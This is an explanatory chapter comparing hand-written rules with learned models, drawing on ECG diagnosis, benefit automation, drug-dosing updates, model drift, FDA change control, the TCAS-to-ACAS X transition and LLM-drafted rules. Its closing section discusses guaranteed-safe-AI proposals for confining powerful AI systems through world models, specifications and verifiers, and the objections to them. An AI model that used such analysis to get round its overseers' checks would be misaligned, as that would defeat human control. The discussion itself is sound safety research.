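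A written exclusion rule catches only the cases its writers foresaw, but it catches those every time if the input is right, regardless of how confident a network is. The STEMI criteria, for example, exclude patients with a pacemaker that drives the heart's lower chambers, a thickened heart muscle or a particular fault in the heart's electrical conduction. About 2,500 of the Swedish patients belonged to these groups, and 56 of them had a blocked artery. Queen of Hearts scored them all, but its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.82. By subtraction, it detected about 30% of their blocked arteries, compared with 55% in everyone else. A doctor who looked only at its output would not have known that these results were less reliable.

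A hospital could put a written exclusion in front of a network, sending all 2,500 of these patients to a cardiologist and using confidence thresholds for the rest. The exclusion would handle the weakness doctors already know about, and the thresholds would catch some of the cases nobody had thought of.

### Does visible reasoning make rules safer?

People who prefer rules for high-stakes decisions often argue that anyone can read them and find the mistakes. The argument is strongest for a small rule base. A mechanic can see in about a minute that the four car rules ignore alternators, but nobody could find such a gap by inspecting a network's weights.

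The advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows. Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, point out that medical rule sets often contain hundreds of rules, which makes it hard to tell which facts about a patient matter most or how they interact. They propose a program that maps the facts and the strength of their connections. The map may well be useful, but a reader who needs it depends on software to understand the rules. Software that checks a rule base for gaps and conflicts also helps, but it can't check whether the rules are true.

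Readable rules are also only part of an ECG program. Karim and colleagues found that a rule-based program had labeled four ECGs normal even though they met the STEMI criteria. The program may have measured the tracings differently, or its maker may have used other limits. A doctor who knows the published criteria can't tell which, because a commercial program's measurements and code generally aren't public.

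Researchers can partly show how a network reached its output. Toba and colleagues coloured the parts of each tracing that most influenced their network's output. The colours can show a cardiologist that the network reacted to the wrong part of the heartbeat. But if it reacted to the right part, they don't show what it found there or why that led to "abnormal". MYCIN's answer to HOW was much more useful for checking its reasoning, since it included the rule and the facts that satisfied it.

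Even a visible mistake can last for years, as Robodebt's averaging rule did, if the people who can see it lack the power to stop it or don't use that power. Because the rule treated every case the same way, it also did damage on a large scale. Suppose 10,000 claimants have uneven earnings like Dana's. If human officers misread 5% of these cases, they make about 500 mistakes, while a wrong averaging rule makes 10,000. A frozen network can spread an error just as widely, so the danger comes from using one automated system for everyone, whether or not people wrote its rules.

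Rules make it easier to find related errors after the first mistake comes to light. Once a tribunal has found that averaging produced one false debt, an engineer can search for every other debt that the same rule produced, provided the program recorded which rule it used. With scattered human errors, someone has to reopen each case. With a neural network, an engineer can rerun the faulty case and get the same wrong answer, but no written condition identifies the other people affected, so the engineer has to guess what they have in common and test the guess. With a language model whose wording and conclusions vary, even reproducing the first mistake may be difficult.

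This advantage matters a lot where an agency can still correct its decisions, as with benefits or tax. It matters much less in an emergency department, where a patient with a blocked artery can't wait for someone to trace the error. The network detected 143 patients whom the STEMI criteria missed, which is a strong reason to use it there, even though it is less readable, with a doctor still reading the ECG.

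## Maintenance and adaptability compared with learned systems

A hospital that installs a rule-based dosing program or a neural network for reading ECGs will use it for years, during which guidelines, drugs and patients will change. Which kind of system is easier to keep up to date depends a good deal on whether anyone announces the changes.

### One revised guideline in two systems

A hypothetical heart drug leaves the body through the kidneys, and its guideline calls for halving the dose if a patient's kidney function score is below 30. Researchers then find that the drug also builds up in patients with somewhat better kidney function, so a revised guideline raises the limit to 45.

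With a rule-based system, somebody has to notice the revision, usually a pharmacist who keeps up with the guidelines. If nobody has that job, the program will keep using 30, much as Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework kept applying the old law. The edit changes only one number, but it can conflict with other rules. Suppose another rule warns the doctor whenever a patient with a score of 30 or more gets only half the standard dose. After the edit, the program recommends half the standard dose for a patient with a score of 40 and then warns that the dose is too low.

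The engineer should therefore search for every rule that uses the old limit, then run the stored cases to check that the answer changes for a patient with a score of 40 and stays the same for patients with scores of 25 and 60. Gárate and colleagues keep the test cases for their antibiotic adviser in a fixed, versioned set, so an unexpected output can come only from a change to the rules, the cases or the test procedure. Here a clinician would also have to approve a new version of the cases, because the correct new dose would fail against the old version.

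Now suppose the hospital uses a network trained on five years of prescriptions. Doctors gave patients with a score of 40 the full dose throughout those years, so every example of such a patient is now wrong. The hospital has several options, none of them very good:

- It can wait for new prescriptions and retrain on those. Until then the network gives bad advice, and doctors who follow it will fill the new data with the old dose.
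- It can correct the old records and retrain. Someone has to write a short program that halves the dose for scores from 30 to 45, which amounts to writing the rule.
- It can leave the network alone and add a rule that halves its recommendation for these patients.

Retraining also changes the whole network, so the hospital has to retest everything. If the old version made 500 errors on 10,000 test cases and the new one makes 400, it may have corrected 250 old errors and introduced 150 new ones, perhaps in patients with no kidney trouble. An engineer who edits a rule can at least list the other rules that use the same facts.

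Large language models are much easier to update, because the hospital can put the revised guideline into the model's instructions in a few minutes, without retraining. The hospital would still have to test whether the model applies the new limit to every relevant patient, since the old limit probably appears many times in the training data.

Gárate and colleagues say that rules are generally updated explicitly, while learned models may need retraining and revalidation. They base this comparison on the design of the two kinds of system and did not measure what either costs to maintain.

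Learned systems have an advantage when a change goes unannounced. Suppose patients start taking a popular herbal remedy that makes the body clear the drug more slowly. No guideline mentions it, but overdoses become more common among people who take it. If the hospital's records show which patients take the remedy, a network retrained on recent outcomes could pick up the pattern before anyone understands it. A rule base will stay wrong until a person finds the pattern and writes a rule.

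### Measured drift in learned models

In a 2017 study of American veterans' hospitals, Sharon Davis and colleagues measured slow drift in predictive models. They trained seven models on 2003 admissions to predict which patients would develop sudden kidney damage, then tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients by risk, but the risks they predicted became too high. This error grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

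This kind of drift is fairly easy to repair. If patients with a predicted risk of 10% now suffer kidney damage only 6% of the time, engineers can rescale the model's output without retraining it. But they have to detect the drift first, and an accuracy check that measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk would not reveal it.

Drift can also be abrupt. When COVID-19 reached the United States in 2020, Andrew Wong and colleagues counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model at 24 hospitals. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off that April. A written rule might have done no better, because COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, which are two of the four SIRS criteria.

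Some apparent drift comes from the data feed. Another Michigan team compared an infection model's performance on past records with its performance in live use a year later. The AUC fell from 0.778 to 0.767, and the team attributed most of the gap to differences in how the live system obtained its data. Retraining on old records would not fix that problem, just as rereading the amiodarone rule would not have revealed the changed drug code in Boston.

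Retraining can make a model worse if doctors have been acting on its warnings. Suppose a model warns that a patient is likely to die, and urgent treatment saves the patient. The patient's record now pairs the danger signs with survival, so a model retrained on such records gives those signs less weight. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. With the model set to catch 90% of true cases, its specificity (the share of other patients it correctly did not flag) fell by between 9% and 39% after one retraining. The effect in a real hospital depends on how often doctors act on the warnings and how well the treatment works.

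The evidence shows that learned models drift and that updating them has its own risks. But nobody seems to have run a rule-based system and a learned one through the same years of changes and recorded the cost of keeping each accurate, so we can't tell which kind of system is cheaper to maintain.

### Change control plans at the FDA

In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This works for a device that changes every few years, but a company that wants to retrain a neural network twice a year might spend more time on applications than on retraining. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can later make the changes described in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows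 the plan.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts. Take a company that sells a network for finding blocked arteries:

1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The company might plan to retrain the network every six months on ECGs from new hospitals.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each version. It might require that a new version miss no more blocked arteries than the current one, in women and men separately, on ECGs kept out of training.
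3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

If a retrained version fails its test, the company can't release it under the plan. To have the network diagnose a different disease, the company has to apply again. A company could also write a plan for regular updates to a rule-based device, because Congress did not restrict these plans to learned software.

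The main advantage of such a plan is that the company has to choose its pass mark before seeing the new version's results, when it has less reason to choose a convenient one. The main weakness, which exclusion rules share, is that a plan covers only the changes somebody foresaw. A hospital could not have relied on one to decide what to do about COVID-19. The reference data can also go out of date, and a company that tests every version on the same ECGs will gradually select versions that happen to do well on them.

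### Replacing the rules of TCAS

Aviation has already replaced an important hand-written system, TCAS, with a computed one. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system involved at Überlingen, was a success by most measures. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) cites an estimate that it cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and by about 62 when both do and their pilots follow its instructions.

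But the rules were based on assumptions about traffic in the 1990s. As airspace became busier, aircraft flew closer together in normal operations, and TCAS issued more and more unnecessary advisories. The developers found this hard to correct. According to Katz and colleagues, who include several of the replacement's developers, changing a rule or a parameter could have far-reaching effects on both collision risk and alerts that were difficult to predict, so even small changes needed extensive analysis.

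Others who worked on the replacement described the same problem. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) called the logic "difficult to modify". Mike Castle, a contributor to the *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, told the Flight Safety Foundation that "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode", meaning the step-by-step specification of the rules. All these people had a new system to promote, but their account is believable because XCON's engineers had much the same trouble with rules whose effects depended on one another.

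After the Überlingen collision, engineers added logic to TCAS to handle a crew that disobeys its advisory. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) argues that this fixed only one specific situation, and that making TCAS robust to the full range of pilots' behaviour required a different design.

#### How ACAS X computes its advice

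The new design, ACAS X, stores its logic as a large table of numbers. For aircraft that climb or descend to avoid each other, each entry describes a situation by the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The entry gives the expected penalty for each possible advisory, and the program chooses the advisory with the lowest.

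Engineers set the basic penalties, which are very large for a near-collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. They also supply probabilities for what each aircraft will do next, including how long pilots take to respond. A method called dynamic programming then fills in the table, working backwards from the moment of possible collision.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Let a collision cost 1,000 and an alert cost 1. Near the end, the aircraft are in one of two situations:

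| Situation | Expected cost without an alert | Expected cost with an alert | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On course to pass very close | 10% × 1,000 = 100 | 1 + 1% × 1,000 = 11 | Alert (11) |
| Likely to pass safely | 0.05% × 1,000 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.01% × 1,000 = 1.1 | No alert (0.5) |

Several seconds earlier, the program can't yet determine which situation will arise. Suppose the chance of passing very close is 5% if it waits, and an alert now would ensure the safer situation. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 11 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 1.03. Alerting now has a loss of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it is better to wait. If the chance were 20%, the expected loss from waiting would be 2.6, and the program should alert at once. Alerting immediately is better when the chance is above about 9.5%.

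The real table has to cover up to 10 million situations, yet Kochenderfer and colleagues could compute it in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. Some of its entries also delayed an alert when the aircraft were at nearly the same height, because it was not yet clear which would end up above the other. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. They could work out the reason from the costs and probabilities, which are much easier to read than 10 million entries.

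*ACAS X*, a page by the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, describes the system as using machine learning, but the optimiser was not trained on encounters labelled with the right manoeuvre. It calculated the best advice from a model that engineers had built. The developers did use data to test the advice in simulation, with encounter models that Katz and colleagues describe as fitted to nine months of American radar tracks. ACAS X also keeps some restrictions outside the main table, such as penalties that discourage orders to descend near the ground.

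#### What improved and what did not

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared a prototype with TCAS in simulation. Collision risk was 47% lower. (The paper also gives an improvement of 54%, which appears to be the share of the risk that remained.) The advisories changed as follows:

| Type of encounter | Advisories from ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Aircraft flying level, 500 feet apart in height | 23,481 fewer (56%) |
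| Aircraft level or levelling off, 1,000 feet apart | 1,579 fewer (78%) |
| Approaches to closely spaced parallel runways | 2,783 more (38%) |
| Overall alert rate | 40% lower |

The optimiser did badly on parallel approaches, in which two aircraft land side by side on separate runways, because its model did not include them. Without information about the second runway, a program treats such landings as dangerous. The omission had the same effect as a missing rule, and computing the table more precisely would not have helped.

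Uploading a new table is simpler than rewriting code, but the table is no simpler to test. Katz and colleagues report that tuning ACAS X took 15 months of repeatedly adjusting the logic and rerunning simulations. Two major flight tests used 279 scripted encounters. A nine-month trial in ordinary American airspace then showed that the traffic warnings and the tracking of other aircraft still needed changes.

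The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes both TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X as in use under Europe's requirements, so the older TCAS rules will remain in use for a long time.

Aviation has an unusually good way to notice drift. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts the details, and researchers collect them. The developers of ACAS X could replay more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted. Few hospitals keep comparable records of their alerts, though they could do so whether the alerts come from rules or neural networks.

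### Rules drafted by a language model

In ACAS X, engineers abandoned hand-written rules to make the logic easier to revise. Another approach is to keep the rules but have a language model write them. People can review the rules before a fixed program applies them, and the language model is not involved in individual decisions.

Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, built a tool of this kind for processing text. One task was to find personal information in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights so that someone could remove it. The rules are patterns of characters. For instance, one rule looks for "Mr", "Mrs", "Dr" or "Justice" followed by a capital letter. The tool works in a loop:

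1. The language model receives a description of the task and some labelled examples, and writes a first set of rules.
2. An ordinary program runs the rules on labelled examples kept apart for testing and groups the mistakes, such as missed names or passages marked with the wrong type.
3. The language model sees the kinds of mistake, with examples from the training data, and proposes a patch.
4. The program accepts the patch only if the overall score on the separate examples does not fall, or if precision improves.
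5. People can inspect the rules and add comments, which go into the next patch.

Precision (*P*) is the share of marked passages that are personal information, and recall (*R*) is the share of personal information that the rules mark. The overall score, F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either *P* or *R* is low.

When two rules of equal priority disagree, the tool applies the one with better precision on the separate examples, after a correction for small samples. At the usual 95% confidence level, a rule that was right both times it applied scores about 0.34. A rule that was right 95 times out of 100 scores about 0.89 and takes precedence.

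With a single round of rule writing, the F1 score for dates, quantities and case numbers was 74.2. When the model patched its own mistakes without the acceptance test, the score fell to 63.2 because the patches overfitted the examples it had seen. With the test, the score rose to 83.5. Kovács and colleagues ran each version only once, and repeated runs can differ by about three points, but these gaps are much larger.

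On the benchmark's official test of 127 full judgments, 22 rules found 71.9% of the passages that could identify someone and 83.0% of those that did so directly, such as names. Longformer, a neural network trained for the task, found 91.9% of all the passages and had better precision. At the rate measured in the test, the rules would leave about 170 of every 1,000 direct identifiers in place, which is far too many for a court to publish its judgments without another check.

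The rules did better when they did not have to answer every question. In a test on 200 questions from bank customers, a set of 126 rules answered 125 (62.5%) and made three mistakes, an accuracy of 97.6%. The other 75 questions could go to a person or a language model.

#### Correcting a drafted rule

The team read the rules and saw that the one for quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. They wrote one sentence telling the language model to exclude case numbers, and commented on two other rules in the same round. The repair took 92 seconds.

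| Type of information | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities (commented on) | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Case numbers and other codes (commented on) | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People (commented on) | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates (no comment) | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic details (no comment) | 40.4 | 37.7 |

The 2.7-point drop in the last row may mean the repair damaged something unrelated, but it could also be chance. Ripple-down rules avoid this uncertainty by checking each correction against the saved cases it could affect.

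Somebody would have to update the separate examples before using such a tool on the revised dosing guideline, or the acceptance test would probably reject the correct new rule. The updated examples can't be checked by the language model alone.

### Driving rules that look correct

*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) describes using a language model, GPT-4o mini, to derive logical rules from driving goals. A person states a goal, such as merging safely into heavy traffic. The model lists conditions that would achieve it, combines duplicates, identifies which conditions are necessary and which sets are sufficient, and translates the conditions into logic. A separate program is then meant to check the rules' form, look for contradictions and test whether the rules preserve required safety properties. The paper reports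 results for drafting the rules but not for checking them.

For merging, the model reduced eight conditions to four. It labeled only two necessary when asked about each condition separately, but all four when the procedure removed conditions from the full set one at a time. Rehan and colleagues take this as evidence that conditions can become necessary in combination. But a condition is necessary if the goal can't be reached without it, whatever else is true, so a simpler explanation is that the model gave inconsistent answers.

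The second goal was to keep a constant speed on a motorway. The model produced two supposedly sufficient sets of conditions. One required an attentive driver, a legal speed, good grip and no sudden changes in traffic, but not a road free of obstacles, so a car could satisfy it with a fallen tree ahead.

The translations are also unreliable. The model translated "sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely" into a rule that if traffic is not dense, the distances in front and behind are safe. That is false, since a driver can follow the only other car on the road too closely. The rule is well formed, so a checker would catch the error only if the rule conflicted with a fact or safety property that someone had already written down.

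The model was small and old by 2026 standards. A stronger one would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot. Rehan and colleagues also used ChatGPT to extend the list of legal and safety principles, so the model checked its rules partly against statements generated by another language model.

### Can reviewers keep up?

RuleChef took about 12 minutes to produce 22 rules for the court judgments. At that rate, it could write 880 in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each rule can check 96 in the same time, so an organisation that ran the tool all day would need ten reviewers. They would also have to consider how the new rules interact with the old ones, and as they tired they might well approve any rule that looked reasonable.

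Reviewers therefore can't keep up if they read every rule carefully, unless the organisation slows the tool down. Another way to reduce the work is to ask for fewer rules. In one RuleChef experiment, further rounds of merging and pruning left nine rules that scored about as well as an earlier set of 36. Nine rules take 45 minutes to review at the same pace, though a shorter list isn't much help if each rule has become more complicated.

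A program can also show reviewers what a rule does. Before a new dosing rule goes live, the program can run it on the last 10,000 patients and list those whose recommended dose would change. A pharmacist can review 40 such patients in about an hour. They would notice a patient with a score of 70 on that list at once, even if they had missed the mistake in the rule that put the patient there. The pharmacist should also see some patients whose dose stayed the same, in case the rule missed people it should have covered.

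This method relies on past cases, so it can't reveal a fault that matters only in situations that haven't occurred yet. Programs that check for gaps and conflicts can cover more combinations and keep up with any language model's output. Neither check shows that a rule agrees with medicine or the law. It seems sensible to produce high-stakes rules only as fast as people can review them, even if most of the tool's capacity goes unused.

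### Proving that an AI system stays within limits

Some researchers hope that mathematical proof can do much of the checking that people can't. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes three components for confining powerful AI systems:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
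- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

Suppose a powerful AI system plans how a national electricity grid will use its power stations. The world model contains equations for the stations, lines and demand. The specification requires the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The AI system submits a plan with a proof, and a small, trusted program checks the proof before anyone carries out the plan. Nobody has to understand how the AI system found the plan, because a proof can be easy to check even if it is very hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow weaker guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

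Engineers have compressed the ACAS X collision-avoidance table into neural networks, and Katz and colleagues describe how researchers prove properties of these networks. For example, they can prove that a network will always advise an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the other one is below. The proof covers every such situation, whereas a simulation can test only a sample. This kind of proof is possible because a few numbers describe each situation and the property is easy to state.

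#### The objection that the world cannot be specified

Andrew Dickson made the main objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. To cover the threats that worry people most, such as an AI system that designs a dangerous virus, a world model would have to describe human bodies, laboratories and people's behaviour in great detail. Nobody has such a model or could measure the world accurately enough to use it.

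In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw that let a program read memory that many processors were supposed to keep private. A software security proof based on the processor's documented behavior would have remained mathematically valid, even though an attacker could read the private memory.

Writing the specification is just as difficult. "Keep the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz" is precise, but "do not harm anyone" requires definitions of harm and causation that philosophers and courts still dispute. Even after four decades of writing down everyday knowledge, Cyc's developers had not produced a description of ordinary life complete enough to rely on.

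#### Replies and progress

Supporters reply that a world model can be inexact if it is cautious. The grid model can allow for any wind farm output from zero to the maximum without predicting the wind, and the proof then has to hold for every output in that range. This reply is strong where people can set reliable limits on what may happen. Without such limits, the model must allow for so many possibilities that no useful plan would pass. For example, a model of human behaviour that allows people to do anything at all would rule out nearly every plan that involves them.

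A second reply is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. Sensors compare the grid with the model's predictions, and if they disagree, a simple backup controller takes over. This works if the fault is visible and there is time to respond. It would help little once a plan had released something that nobody could take back.

Supporters can also restrict the proposal to areas with good models, such as power grids, aircraft and some kinds of software. The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up to develop the approach and try it in such areas. But confining AI there would not protect anyone from a general-purpose system run without such confinement.

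Progress has been most obvious in finding proofs. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in a formal language that a computer could check, and AI systems have become much better at such proofs since. This weakens the old complaint that formal proof takes too much expert labour, but Dickson's objection would stand even if proofs took no labour at all.

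Nobody appears to have published a guarantee of this kind for a powerful general-purpose AI system acting in the open world. If someone does, people will still have to judge whether the specification and the world model's assumptions are right. A language model can draft both, but the false rule about safe distances in light traffic shows how easily a mistake can enter at that stage, and the checker would accept a proof built on that rule.
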